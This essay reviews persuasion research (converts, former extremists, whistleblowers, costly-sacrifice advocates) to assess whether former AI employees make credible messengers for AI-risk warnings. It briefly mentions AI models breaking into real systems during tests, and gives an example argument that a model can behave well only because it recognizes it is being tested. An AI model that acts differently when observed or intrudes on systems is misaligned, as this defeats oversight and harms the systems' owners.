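The economics of advice makes the problem easier to see. Berinsky cites a formal model by Calvert (1985), in which an adviser with a known bias is especially informative when he recommends the opposite of what everyone expected. A simple version uses Bayes' rule, which describes how a listener should revise her beliefs after a warning:

new odds = old odds × (chance he would warn if the danger were real) / (chance he would warn if it weren't)

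Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe (odds of 1 to 4) and then hears an executive warn about one. The percentages in this example are invented.

| What the listener believes about the speaker | Would warn if the danger were real | Would warn if it weren't | Her new estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive whose company loses from warnings | 40% | 10% | 50% |
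| Executive whose company gains from warnings | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| Activist | 95% | 90% | 21% |

The same warning from the same executive moves a listener by 30 points if she thinks warnings hurt his company, but by only 4 if she thinks they help it. She can discount the warning without thinking he is lying, because he would probably have said the same thing anyway.

People who hear executives' warnings as marketing suspect at least three different motives. The simplest is to boast about the product's power, since a product that could end the world must be impressive. Another, described by Axios, is to help with fundraising. The third is to win strict rules that would hold back smaller rivals. These suspicions should have different effects. Someone who hears a boast will probably doubt the danger, while someone who suspects a plot against rivals may believe in the danger and oppose the law.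 Survey questions only about support for regulation would not distinguish between these two reactions.

No published poll appears to have measured how common any of these readings is, and the indirect evidence is thin. Conservatives in Engagious's focus groups responded coolly, and Anthropic's survey found low trust in AI companies, but neither finding shows what motive people see in executives' warnings.

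An admission that seems to hurt the speaker can also serve as advertising. When Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests, it embarrassed itself and also showed how capable the models were.

Repetition should also weaken the effect. In 2018, according to a Gallup poll that The Monkey Cage cites, 35% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats attributed global warming to human activity, so a Republican who did so in public was still unusual. By late September 2026, most Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, and an executive's warning can hardly surprise people who have heard several that month. Former employees' warnings would lose their effect in the same way if resigning with a public warning became routine.

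A former employee who owns no shares in the company has no financial interest in promoting its products, and this may be a better reason to use her as a messenger than any surprise she causes. It matters only to listeners who know she has no shares. It also does not rule out knowledge bias, because a sceptic can say that she still believes the company's advertising.

Researchers could measure what audiences expect without running a full experiment. They could follow Wood's use of a separate group of students and ask people, before showing them any warning, how likely an AI executive, a serving researcher and a former researcher would each be to say that AI might cause a catastrophe. They could also ask whether saying so would help or hurt that person. If most people expect all three to say it, the results for the criminal who wanted stronger policing are a poor guide to how people will react.

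## Former insiders and converts on other subjects

A convert is an unusual kind of surprising speaker because the audience knows from his past what he used to believe. A former AI employee who once defended her company's work and now calls it dangerous is a convert, although some people join AI companies already worried about the technology. Researchers have tested how audiences respond to a convert on genetically modified crops, and have compared former extremists with other people who warn against extremism.

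### An environmentalist who changed his mind

Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, helped lead the movement against genetically modified (GM) crops, then came to support them. He explained why in a 2013 speech to the Oxford Farming Conference. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment from spring 2017 in which American adults saw excerpts from the speech. Every participant saw Lynas, and the experiment varied what he said about his past.

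In the benefits-only clip, Lynas said that GM crops need less insecticide, they bring farmers in developing countries billions of dollars, farmers want them enough to pirate them, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional methods. In the short conversion clip, he said that he used to believe the opposite on all four points and now considered those beliefs myths. In the long conversion clip, he also explained how he changed his mind. He had realized that the anti-GM movement was anti-science, which didn't fit with his own reliance on science when he campaigned about climate change, so he read more of the research.

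After watching a clip, participants said whether Lynas had changed his mind. They then answered five questions about GM food, such as whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. Finally, they rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of his four arguments. The main analysis includes 597 of the 727 participants. With about 200 people per clip, the smallest detectable difference is roughly 0.28 SD.

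| Clip | Length | Viewers who said he had changed his mind | Credibility, compared with benefits only | Argument strength, compared with benefits only | Attitude to GM food, compared with benefits only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits only | 1:30 | 54% | – | – | – |
| Short conversion | 1:23 | 92% | 0.02 SD (−0.19 to 0.22) | 0.28 SD (0.08 to 0.48) | about 0.11 SD (−0.09 to 0.31) |
| Long conversion | 3:15 | 91% | 0.11 SD (−0.08 to 0.31) | 0.28 SD (0.09 to 0.47) | about 0.17 SD (−0.02 to 0.36) |

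Both conversion clips made Lynas's arguments seem stronger, but neither made him significantly more credible. Lyons and colleagues concluded that converts persuade because their arguments are strong, not because changing sides is a costly signal of sincerity.

The results in the last column are weaker than accounts of the experiment suggest. Lyons and colleagues write that the conversion clips changed attitudes significantly more than the benefits-only clip, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?* reports that people who saw the conversion clips had a more favourable attitude to GM foods. But the paper doesn't report a test of this overall difference. Its regressions are enough to reconstruct the estimates, and the precision of the other two ratings gives rough intervals, both of which include zero. The conversion clips may well have been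 more persuasive, but this experiment doesn't establish that they were.

### What the mediation analysis can show

Lyons and colleagues reached their conclusion through mediation analysis, which tries to separate the different ways a message produces its effect. A mediator is something that the message changes and that in turn changes the outcome. The two possible mediators here were Lynas's credibility and the strength of his arguments.

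The analysis first estimates how much each conversion clip raised each mediator. It then estimates how attitudes to GM food vary with credibility and argument strength among people who saw the same clip. Multiplying the two numbers for a mediator gives its indirect effect, and whatever remains is the direct effect:

total effect = direct effect + (rise in credibility × its link to attitudes) + (rise in argument strength × its link to attitudes)

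For the long conversion clip, on the original scales, this is

−0.024 + (0.129 × 0.046) + (0.277 × 0.530) = 0.129

Argument strength contributes 0.147, slightly more than the whole effect, and credibility contributes 0.006. Lyons and colleagues recalculated these products in 5,000 random resamples of their data to see how much chance could affect them. The indirect effect through argument strength was clearly above zero for both clips. They report no indirect effect through credibility, but the interval printed for the long clip, 0.002 to 0.023, excludes zero, and a minus sign may be missing. Either way, the largest value in the interval is only about 0.03 SD.

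Random assignment makes the rises in credibility and argument strength good evidence of the clips' effects. The links to attitudes are much weaker evidence of causation, because nobody randomly assigned participants to find Lynas credible or his arguments strong. Someone who likes new technology will probably rate the arguments highly and be happy to eat GM food, even if neither opinion caused the other. Attitudes could also have influenced the argument ratings, since participants gave their attitudes first, and a person who has just said that she would eat GM crops has a reason to call the case for them strong.

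The measures of argument strength and attitude also overlap. One argument-strength item was whether an argument "helped me feel confident about GM crops", and one attitude question was how confident participants were that GM foods are safe. Answers to the two would rise and fall together however persuasion works, so argument strength may look like a better explanation than it is.

For credibility, the analysis may instead understate the effect. The estimated link between credibility and attitudes, 0.046, comes from comparing people who gave the arguments the same rating. If trusting Lynas makes his arguments seem stronger, the analysis attributes that part of his influence to the arguments. On the generous assumption that a point of credibility affects attitudes as much as a point of argument strength, the long clip's small rise in credibility would account for about half of its total effect.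 The short clip hardly raised credibility, so credibility would still account for very little of its effect.

Lynas's conversion made no detectable difference to how credible viewers found him. This is a simpler argument against the credibility explanation because it doesn't depend on the doubtful links. It is also the most useful result for anyone thinking about former AI employees, but the comparison was weak because more than half of those who saw the benefits-only clip said that Lynas had changed his mind, although he didn't mention doing so. Some were no doubt guessing at a yes/no question. Others may have inferred it because the title card said he had written two books on climate change, and they didn't expect such a person to defend GM crops.

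The conversion clips therefore raised the share who thought he was a convert by only about 38 percentage points. If believing this made him 0.3 SD more credible, his average credibility would have differed between the clips by about 0.11 SD. That matches the difference found with the long clip and is far less than the study could reliably detect.

### Conversion or rebuttal

The conversion clips also differed from the benefits-only clip by stating objections to GM crops and answering them. Lyons and colleagues note that earlier research found messages that raise and rebut opposing arguments more persuasive than one-sided messages. A plant scientist who had always supported GM crops could make the same kind of rebuttal, such as "many people think these crops need more chemicals, but they need less". If she persuaded people as well as Lynas did, the rebuttal would explain his advantage.

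The experiment had no such speaker. Lynas's arguments seemed stronger when he presented them as a change of mind, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the change of mind from the effect of the format that came with it. Viewers of the long clip heard nearly two more minutes about how and why he had changed his mind, yet they rated his arguments no higher than viewers of the short clip did. The story of the conversion seems to have added little to the contrast between old and new beliefs alone. However, the ratings covered only the four arguments about crops, so they may have missed any respect viewers gained for his reasoning in general.

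The paper's title, which includes the phrase *Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals*, goes further than the experiment's design allows. Lyons and colleagues suggest that converts may face stigma and lose support from former allies, but no clip told viewers what Lynas had lost. Viewers may have assumed that he lost nothing by changing sides, or even that it helped him sell books. The experiment tested whether a conversion adds credibility when nobody mentions what the convert lost, so it provides little evidence about whether mentioning a sacrifice would add credibility.

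In an experiment by Levine and Valle (1975), which Lyons and colleagues cite, people judged a reformed alcoholic more favourably than a lifelong teetotaller as a speaker against alcohol. The reformed alcoholic differed from the teetotaller both in knowing what drinking is like and in having changed his ways, so the result doesn't show which difference people valued. A former AI employee would combine experience with a change of mind in much the same way.

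Conlin, Kumble and colleagues, in *Re-Routing Persuasion*, tested conversion messages on an audience harder to persuade, American adults who had not been vaccinated against COVID-19. These messages produced more favourable attitudes to vaccination than one-sided messages did, but did not directly reduce resistance to getting vaccinated. As with Lynas, the conversion messages contained a rebuttal, which may again explain the gain.

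The vaccine researchers offered a more specific explanation of why converts might help. In the University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, they suggest that unvaccinated readers recognized their own doubts in the convert, became less sure of their judgement and examined the arguments more closely. If this is right, the best convert is someone who used to agree with the audience. A member of the public who thinks fears about AI are silly may have little in common with a researcher who spent years inside an AI company, especially one who was worried from the start. A former sceptic might be a better messenger for that person, even if he has never worked in the industry.

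### Former extremists and the police

Governments and charities often ask former extremists to warn others against joining extremist groups, on the theory that they are especially believable. Koehler, Clubb and colleagues (2023) tested this theory in *Don't Kill the Messenger*, using a representative sample of British adults recruited through YouGov. Of these experiments, theirs comes closest to a direct test of insider status, because it randomly assigned the messenger and kept the warning short and similar across groups.

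Each participant read a warning about the threat of far-right recruitment. Four groups read it from the perspective of a former right-wing extremist, a victim of far-right violence, a social worker or a police officer, and a fifth group read it without any named source. Participants then rated the information on trustworthiness, accuracy, fairness, completeness and lack of bias. The sample was 2,082 people after Koehler and colleagues removed those who failed attention checks. The differences and intervals below are calculated from the averages and SDs they report for each group.

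| Comparison messenger | Former extremist's credibility minus this messenger's (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Police officer | −0.24 SD (−0.37 to −0.11) |
| Social worker | −0.21 SD (−0.34 to −0.07) |
| Victim | −0.09 SD (−0.21 to 0.04) |
| No named source | 0.01 SD (−0.13 to 0.15) |

The former extremist did no better than an unsigned text and clearly worse than the police officer. Koehler and colleagues treat only the gap with the police officer as significant, but their averages suggest that the gap with the social worker is also more than chance. The differences are still modest, since the messenger explained about 1% of the variation in credibility ratings.

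Koehler and colleagues emphasize that former extremists lacked credibility with the people who most need to hear their warnings. They had no sample of extremists, so they used three questions about immigration and other cultures to identify participants whose attitudes were closer to the far right. These participants found the former extremist less credible than the average participant did, but they rated the unsigned text lower still. In the regression, people one SD above the average in ethnocentrism (the belief that one's own culture is superior) rated the former extremist about 0.19 SD higher than the unsigned text, while people one SD below the average rated him about 0.14 SD lower. Both estimates are imprecise, but the difference between them is statistically significant. A former extremist's name may therefore make a text slightly more credible to people who resemble his old associates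 and less credible to people who never sympathized with them.

Police officers did better than the former insider with both kinds of reader, though, so he wasn't the best choice even for a friendly audience.

Former extremists did better in a German replication. Koehler, Becker and Clubb (2025) conclude in *Lived Experience and Messenger Credibility*, from an experiment with 2,004 adults, that institutional messengers may be more credible because of their professional expertise. But according to CNA's *Choosing Credible Messengers for Preventing Violent Extremism* (2026), the credibility of police officers, social workers and former extremists did not differ significantly, and all three were more credible than an unsigned text. Victims were the least credible of the named messengers. If former extremists and victims are grouped together as people who speak from experience, the group does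 worse than the professionals, mostly because of the victims.

The German experiment had about 400 people per messenger, enough that it would probably have detected a gap between former extremists and police as large as the British one. The gap in Germany was probably smaller. The two countries may differ in how familiar people are with former extremists who do this work, or in what they think of the police. The former extremist did not do better than the professionals in either country.

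A former AI employee has some advantages over a former extremist. She has done nothing that most people consider shameful, and her old job is a professional qualification, so she may benefit from the same respect for expertise that helped the police. In a test about AI, the nearest equivalent to the police officer might be a government inspector. Koehler and colleagues also suggest that audiences can't see what a former extremist risks or loses by speaking out and may suspect him of wanting money or attention. People could easily suspect the same of a researcher who appears on several television channels within days of resigning.

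Both experiments measured credibility, not whether readers became more worried about extremism. They also used a brief, general warning that left out most of what a former extremist would normally talk about. Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that a personal story might have produced a different result.

### Attacks on Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, told Congress in 2021 that the company knew its products were harming children. Berezin's *Regulating Facebook* describes a message test from that November with 1,199 American adults. The test measured the effect of reading an attack on Haugen, but it didn't compare her with another messenger.

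In the attack, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro called Haugen a "partisan activist", said she had donated to left-wing Democrats and was working with Democratic operatives, and urged Congress to reject her call for regulation. Support for stricter regulation of Facebook was 10 points lower among people who read the attack than among people who read an unrelated message. The difference was 20 points among Trump voters and close to zero among Biden voters.

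The test had six groups, so each probably had about 200 people, and the margin of error on the 10-point drop is nearly 10 points. The true effect could be anywhere from near zero to near 20 points. For Trump voters, the margin is at least 14 points, because each group probably contained fewer than 100 of them. Shapiro's message also attacked Haugen and argued against regulation at the same time, so a Republican who had never heard of Haugen could have turned against regulation simply because a conservative opposed it.

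The attack closely resembles Townhall's article about Coxon's connections. If the Haugen result is roughly right, such an attack can reduce support for regulation among people who share the attacker's politics, regardless of what the insider has given up.

The same test suggests a remedy. Some participants read Shapiro's attack followed by a statement from Roger Wicker, a Republican senator, about Facebook's own research on the harm Instagram did to teenage girls. Among Trump voters, this reversed the whole drop. Wicker could cite the research without mentioning Haugen, and a message that involved neither of them, accusing Facebook of breaking the law, also reversed the whole drop. The groups were again small, but people apparently didn't need to trust Haugen to support regulating Facebook.

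Anti-smoking campaigns have also used people with ties to the industry, but they provide even less evidence about the effect of the messenger. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids describes a study in which one of the advertisements that teenagers rated most effective featured a former Marlboro Man who had died of lung cancer. Other advertisements about real people and the consequences of smoking also rated well, so his illness may explain the rating even if his past work promoting the brand had no effect.

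### When a scientist could give the same reasons

A former AI employee often makes an argument as well as telling her own story. She might say, "I used to think that testing would catch dangerous behaviour before release, but I learned that a model can behave well only because it recognizes the test." A university scientist could make the same argument by saying, "Companies say that testing will catch dangerous behaviour before release, but a model can behave well only because it recognizes the test." Both statements raise an objection and answer it. If the Lynas clips persuaded people by rebutting an objection, the two statements should be about equally persuasive, and a campaign could use whichever speaker was available.

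A scientist can't replace a former insider whose warning rests on something only she saw, such as managers ignoring a failed test. He can repeat her account, but listeners still have to trust her. A document would help more, because other people can check it and a messenger like Wicker can present it to an audience that dislikes the original source. Insiders who leave with only an opinion about the risk offer less that a scientist couldn't.

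Lynas moved from alarm about GM crops to reassurance, and towards the view of most scientists. A former AI employee who becomes alarmed moves the other way, on a question that still divides experts. Lyons and colleagues warn that conversions from support to opposition may work differently. Their participants also had little invested in genetic modification. Only 8% said they knew a lot about it, and 19% considered it very or extremely important. People who have spent months reading and arguing about AI may be harder to persuade in any format.

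Even if former insiders are no more persuasive than other speakers, they may be better at getting people to listen. An article from Ontario Tech University argues that people may be more willing to attend a talk against extremism if a former extremist is giving it. A survey experiment can't detect this advantage, because researchers pay every participant to read the warning. If Coxon's job history helped his post spread, it brought the warning to people who would have ignored a scientist. Researchers could test this by showing participants several headlines, randomly varying whether one of them mentions a former AI researcher or a professor, and recording which article they open.

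## Speakers who pay a personal price

The experiments on Mark Lynas and on former extremists did not tell participants what the speaker had lost by speaking out. To test whether a stated sacrifice persuades people, researchers have to keep the speaker's role the same and vary only the sacrifice. Nobody appears to have done this with lost pay or forfeited equity. The closest experiments are about climate advocates who do or don't follow their own advice, and scientists who risk arrest by joining climate protests.

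### Advocates with and without solar panels

Between 2012 and 2015, 56 towns in Connecticut ran a campaign called Solarize, which offered residents a group price on solar panels for a limited time. In each town, a volunteer ambassador encouraged people to sign up. About a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the campaign themselves. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) found that these ambassadors recruited 38% more residents than the others. After adjustment for the type and timing of the campaign, the gap was 19 installations per town (95% confidence interval 4 to 34).

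The ambassadors chose whether to install, so those who did may have been more enthusiastic or lived in towns with better installers. To account for this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues compared ambassadors by whether their roofs were suitable, since some were unsuitable because of shade, for example. An unsuitable roof stops an ambassador from installing but presumably doesn't affect the ambassador's enthusiasm or the quality of local installers. The estimate based on roofs was 27 extra installations per town (10 to 45).

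This is good evidence that installing panels made ambassadors more effective, but it doesn't show why. An ambassador who has them can explain the paperwork and tell neighbours what he paid, which would help even if nobody had doubted his sincerity.

Kraft-Todd and colleagues investigated the reason in two online experiments. In the first, 200 Americans read an appeal from an ambassador who had either chosen to install panels through the campaign or chosen not to, then rated how likely they were to install panels themselves. In the second, 399 people read the same material and also imagined overhearing the ambassador say in confidence that he did or did not believe in solar power. The table gives the average ratings on a seven-point scale. The two approximate figures are calculated from the other averages, assuming groups of equal size.

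| What participants knew of the ambassador's private view | He installed panels | He did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.06 | 3.97 |
| He believed in solar power | about 5.5 | 4.89 |
| He did not believe in it | 2.46 | about 2.3 |

When participants knew nothing about the ambassador's private view, installing solar panels raised their interest by 0.75 SD. But an ambassador who believed in solar power and had no panels was almost as persuasive as one who had panels but whose view was unknown. The overheard remark had a much larger effect than the panels. Installing panels seems to have persuaded people mainly by showing them what the ambassador thought, so it mattered less when they could learn this another way.

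A third experiment, with 1,206 people, tested four less common habits: wearing a mask in public when ill, replacing a lawn with more sustainable ground cover, buying carbon offsets for flights, and buying only used goods. Advocates who practised the habit were 0.33 SD more persuasive (0.21 to 0.44), less than half the effect in the first solar experiment.

These results are hard to apply to sacrifice because the ambassador without panels had chosen not to install them, and every group that read the appeal also learned whether the ambassador had installed panels. Not installing them may have hurt one ambassador more than installing them helped the other. Kraft-Todd and colleagues argue that hypocrisy can't explain the result, because the believer without panels did far better than the doubter with them. That shows people care more about belief than about hypocrisy, but hypocrisy could still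 explain part of the gap between the two ambassadors in the first experiment.

Installing solar panels is also hardly a sacrifice. With tax incentives, most buyers start saving money after a few years, so the ambassadors who installed them were taking the same deal they recommended to others.

### Climate researchers and their own energy use

Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019), in *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, tested whether a speaker's conduct affects support for a law, which is closer to what most AI campaigners want. They asked 3,646 Americans to imagine a talk by a leading climate researcher who recommended saving energy and adopting one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. An audience member then asked how much energy he used at home. In one version, he had a modest house with a low energy bill and paid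 slightly more for green electricity. In the other, he had a large house with a high bill and had not switched to green electricity.

On a credibility scale from −1 to 1, the researcher scored 0.51 with the modest house and 0.07 with the large one. An experiment the same team published in 2016 gave similar scores of 0.55 and 0.00. The 2019 gap is very large for a few sentences about a house, at about 1 SD, with the spread of answers estimated from the regression results.

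Support for the policies changed much less. It was about 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale (slightly more than 0.2 SD) when the researcher had the modest house. For renewable energy, already the most popular policy, the difference was only 0.07 points and not statistically significant.

Part of the credibility gap comes from how credibility was measured. One of the six items asked whether the researcher's behaviour was consistent with his advice, something participants had just been told. A shift from "agree" to "disagree" on that item alone would account for 0.17 of the 0.44-point gap.

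Attari and colleagues suggest that credibility is the main influence on support for a policy, because people who rated the researcher as more credible were also much more supportive. But their experiment gives reason to think this link isn't entirely causal. If it were, a credibility gap of 0.44 would have changed support by 0.19 to 0.41 points, depending on the policy. The actual changes were about 0.2 points or less. Some people probably trust climate researchers and support climate policies for the same reasons, such as already being worried about the climate.

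In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues described a researcher who had once flown a lot or used a great deal of energy at home. Some participants read that he had since made modest changes, such as fitting efficient light bulbs, and others that he had made drastic ones, such as moving to a smaller house and installing solar panels. Both kinds of change restored his credibility to about the level of a researcher with a low carbon footprint. People seem to judge an advocate on what he does now, so a researcher who spent years building AI before leaving may not lose much credibility for it.

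### Whether a greater sacrifice helps more

An advocate who follows her own advice could gain credit for the effort or just avoid looking like a hypocrite. To separate these explanations, researchers need to include at least one advocate who does more than consistency requires, as Sparkman and Attari (2020) did in *Credibility, communication, and climate change*.

Their 2,204 participants read about Katherine Branner, who was either a climate scientist giving a talk or a neighbour. She encouraged people to consider a renewable electricity plan that cost about 10% more than the standard one, and described her own habits. In the unsustainable version, she had not signed up for the plan, ate a lot of meat and made no effort to fly less. In the moderate version, she had signed up, ate less meat than before and avoided flying when she could. In the strict version, she had also signed up, ate no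 meat or cheese, never flew and had one of the most efficient homes in the country.

| Branner's lifestyle | Credibility (−1 to 1) | Participants' interest in the plan (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsustainable | 0.24 | 2.73 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 3.06 |
| Strict | 0.56 | 2.96 |

A moderate lifestyle raised the speaker's credibility by about 1 SD and participants' interest by 0.28 SD compared with an unsustainable one. A strict lifestyle made no difference to her credibility compared with a moderate one and seemed to lower interest slightly, although this could be chance (95% CI −0.23 to 0.02 points, *p* = 0.09). The interval practically rules out any useful gain in interest from strictness.

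Sparkman and Attari suggest that some people felt judged by the strict Branner and dismissed her to protect their opinion of themselves, which is called do-gooder derogation. They did not measure whether anyone felt judged, and the drop was small, so the evidence for this is weak. The finding that her strictness brought no bonus is more secure. It fits with the result for the reformed researchers, who regained about as much credibility with light bulbs as with a smaller house.

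Even with this design, we can't tell whether describing some effort worked better for Branner than saying nothing about herself, because every version of her described her habits. We can tell only that going from some effort to great effort didn't help.

An unsustainable lifestyle reduced interest more for the scientist than for the neighbour. Interest was 0.51 points higher with the moderate lifestyle than with the unsustainable one among participants who read about the scientist, and 0.18 points higher among those who read about the neighbour. If audiences hold experts to a higher standard, an AI researcher whose conduct contradicts her warning would lose more of their interest than an ordinary campaigner would.

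### Scientists who risk arrest

Arrest is a clearer sacrifice than a green electricity plan, but it can also put people off because many dislike disruptive protest. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed 636 Americans two profiles of environmental scientists. One scientist organized street protests and had recently been arrested for helping to block railway cars. The other taught classes and organized a lecture series. Participants rated the arrested scientist as less competent and more hypocritical, and trusted scientists in that field less.

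Thürmer and colleagues describe these losses as small but reliable. However, their experiment can't separate the effect of the arrest from that of the rest of the profile. The arrested scientist called for "drastic action" and spent her free time on protests, while the other scientist answered questions with "evidence-based information". A scientist who organized the same protests without being arrested might have done better or worse. Activism can lower credibility even without an arrest. In an earlier experiment with 491 people, a scientist who attended rallies seemed slightly less competent than one who gave interviews and public lectures, but was no less persuasive.

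*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) better tests the effect of arrest. The researchers gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that led to arrests, and the article mentioned no scientist, a scientist who endorsed the protest, or a scientist who took part. If audiences find people more credible for taking personal risks, taking part should help a scientist's credibility more at the blockade than at the march.

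They reported their results as Bayes factors, which give how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than another. For trust in the scientist, the data were about four times more likely if taking part had the same effect at both kinds of protest. This is modest evidence against the idea that risking arrest earned him more trust. Some readers may have admired him for taking the risk while others thought less of him for joining a blockade, so that the two reactions cancelled out.

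The evidence on persuasion was stronger. The data were 39 times more likely if the scientist's involvement had no effect on people's views on drilling than if it had some effect. Dablander and colleagues also told participants that they might win $100 and asked how much of it they would give to an environmental organization. The scientist's involvement did not increase the donations. But the protest was about a familiar and divisive policy, so one scientist's conduct may have been unlikely to change anyone's mind.

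A 2024 experiment by Friedman, described by both Dablander and colleagues and Thürmer and colleagues, found the opposite pattern. American college students read a mock news article about a decline in wind speeds caused by climate change. They worried more when the scientist in the article was an activist than when he only taught, and more still when police had arrested him at a protest. The effects were around 0.35 SD, but the students did not find him more credible.

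Friedman's result is the best evidence that telling people about a speaker's personal sacrifice can raise concern. The arrest may have suggested to students that the problem was urgent, even though they trusted the scientist no more than before. His participants were mostly left-leaning and unusually supportive of environmental action, so the result may not hold for the general public. It doesn't contradict the result on drilling, because Dablander and colleagues measured support for a policy, not worry. A former AI employee's sacrifice could likewise make people more worried about AI without making them support a particular law.

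### What a whistleblower lost or gained

Whistleblowers resemble former AI employees more closely than protesters do, since they may lose their income for accusing an employer. No published experiment appears to have varied whether a whistleblower suffered retaliation or received a reward and then measured whether the public believed the accusation. Research on whistleblowing is mostly about what makes employees report wrongdoing and how colleagues treat those who do. Some evidence suggests that employees cooperate less with a known whistleblower, and less still with one who has received a reward, but this doesn't show whether they believe the accusation.

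*Controversy matters*, a study of scientists who advocate policies, suggests how much a speaker's apparent motives matter. On flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change, participants who thought the scientist wanted to serve the public rated him as clearly more credible (regression coefficients of 0.26 to 0.41). Those who thought he wanted personal gain rated him as slightly less credible (−0.08 for flu and −0.12 for marijuana, for example). These are correlations, and people who like a scientist will probably think well of his motives. If perceived motives do affect credibility, a sacrifice that only removes suspicion of greed would help a little, and one that convinces people the speaker wants to serve the public would help more.

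Publicity may also make a sacrifice less convincing. *Virtue Discounting* reports that people may be less willing to attribute a good deed to virtue when others can see the deed. A researcher who announces how much money she gave up could therefore seem to want admiration. She might make a better impression if a journalist found and published the amount, although suspicious readers could assume she had told the journalist.

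### Sincerity and accuracy

*Explaining costly religious practices* discusses the theory behind the solar experiments, using the example of someone who believes that blue mushrooms are safe. If he eats one, people have better reason to think he means what he says, and if he is still healthy the next day, they have better reason to think he is right. Solar panels also provide both kinds of evidence, because an ambassador who has owned them for a year knows how much they saved.

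Giving up equity is evidence that a researcher believes her forecast, but not that the forecast is correct. She loses the shares whether or not she is right, and nobody learns more about AI from what happens to her afterwards. People have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs, including predictions that the world was about to end.

Giving up shares can be ambiguous evidence even of sincerity. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within a few years has less use for shares than other people do, so giving them up is a reasonable test of belief. But people also leave jobs and forfeit unvested shares because they are exhausted or dislike their manager. In that case, the loss shows how much they wanted to leave. They may also believe their warning, but not enough to have given up the shares for it.

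Bayes' rule, used earlier for executives' warnings, can show how much difference proof of sincerity should make to a listener. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, then hears a researcher warn of one. An insincere researcher would warn, say, 50% of the time, whether or not the danger was real. A sincere one would warn only if she believed it was, so how informative her warning is depends on her judgement. The table compares a listener who thinks the researcher is 70% likely to be sincere with one who is certain of it because she has made a sacrifice. All the percentages are invented.

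| How often a sincere researcher would warn | New estimate of the risk if she is 70% likely to be sincere | New estimate if she is certainly sincere |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time if the danger is real, 10% if it isn't | 39% | 60% |
| 60% if it is real, 30% if it isn't | 28% | 33% |
| 60% either way | 20% | 20% |

Proof of sincerity adds 21 points for a listener who trusts researchers' judgement, 5 points for one with moderate doubts, and nothing for one who thinks that people in AI companies always talk themselves into believing in doom. To reach the third listener, a campaign would do better to offer evidence about AI than to describe what the researcher gave up.

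### Applying the results to forfeited equity

The most relevant climate result is probably the penalty for inconsistency. A researcher who says her company could kill everyone but keeps working there makes people wonder why she doesn't act on her belief, as does the climate expert with the large house. Resigning removes that inconsistency. Forfeiting equity as well may be more like giving up cheese, an extra effort that didn't help Branner.

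However, some people may think that keeping the shares is also inconsistent, because a former employee who holds them still profits when the company does well. In their view, a speaker would have to forfeit the shares as well as resign, so Coxon, who kept his OpenAI equity, would have removed only part of the contradiction. Others may trust a speaker more for keeping her shares, because her warning could cost her money. The climate experiments and the older ones on unexpected positions don't show which reaction is more common.

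Do-gooder derogation seems less likely when the speaker has given up equity. Branner asked people to change their electricity plan, and they could compare their own habits with hers. Hardly anyone who hears that a researcher gave up her shares has a similar decision to make, so her sacrifice doesn't reflect badly on them. But it may not impress them much if they assume that she was already rich or could easily find another well-paid job.

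The largest persuasive effects in this research are the hardest to apply to former AI insiders. Solar ambassadors asked people to do what they had done themselves, so their choice was useful evidence about whether panels were worth buying. A researcher who forfeits equity is asking the public to accept a forecast or support a law. The effect on support for climate policy, about 0.2 SD, is a closer guide, but it comes from comparing an advocate who followed his own advice with one who openly ignored it. Two former employees who both resigned, one keeping her shares and one forfeiting them, differ much less. Forfeiting shares is therefore likely to raise support for an AI law by less than 0.2 SD, unless audiences see keeping them as serious hypocrisy.

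## How large messenger effects usually are, and a test that would isolate sacrifice

The climate experiments suggested that a messenger's forfeited equity might add at most about 0.2 SD to support for an AI law, or 10 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. Most real campaign material has a much smaller effect.

### What a whole advertisement can do

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, repeated the same experiment in 29 weeks of the 2016 US presidential election. Each time, they randomly assigned a new sample of Americans to watch either current campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, then asked about the candidates. The 59 experiments covered 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting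 intentions by a statistically insignificant 0.7 percentage points.

Advertisements from outside groups worked no better than those from the candidates' own campaigns. This is weak evidence about messengers, because it compares who paid for the advertisements rather than who spoke in them, and the outside groups also made different ones. The overall averages are more useful, because if pictures, argument and speaker together move votes by less than a point, changing only the speaker is unlikely to move them by ten points.

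Voters know presidential candidates well, so persuasion may be easier elsewhere. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through a testing company, Swayable, in 2018 and 2020. The experiments covered 617 video advertisements and more than 500,000 people. Swayable shared every experiment that met the study's criteria, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that had failed.

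The table gives the effects on a 100-point scale of how likely people were to vote for a candidate. The last column is calculated from the SDs, assuming the true effects follow a bell curve.

| Elections | Average effect of an advertisement | SD of the true effects | Average gap between two advertisements picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
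| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

(The article's text puts the first SD at 1.5, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects to 1.4.)

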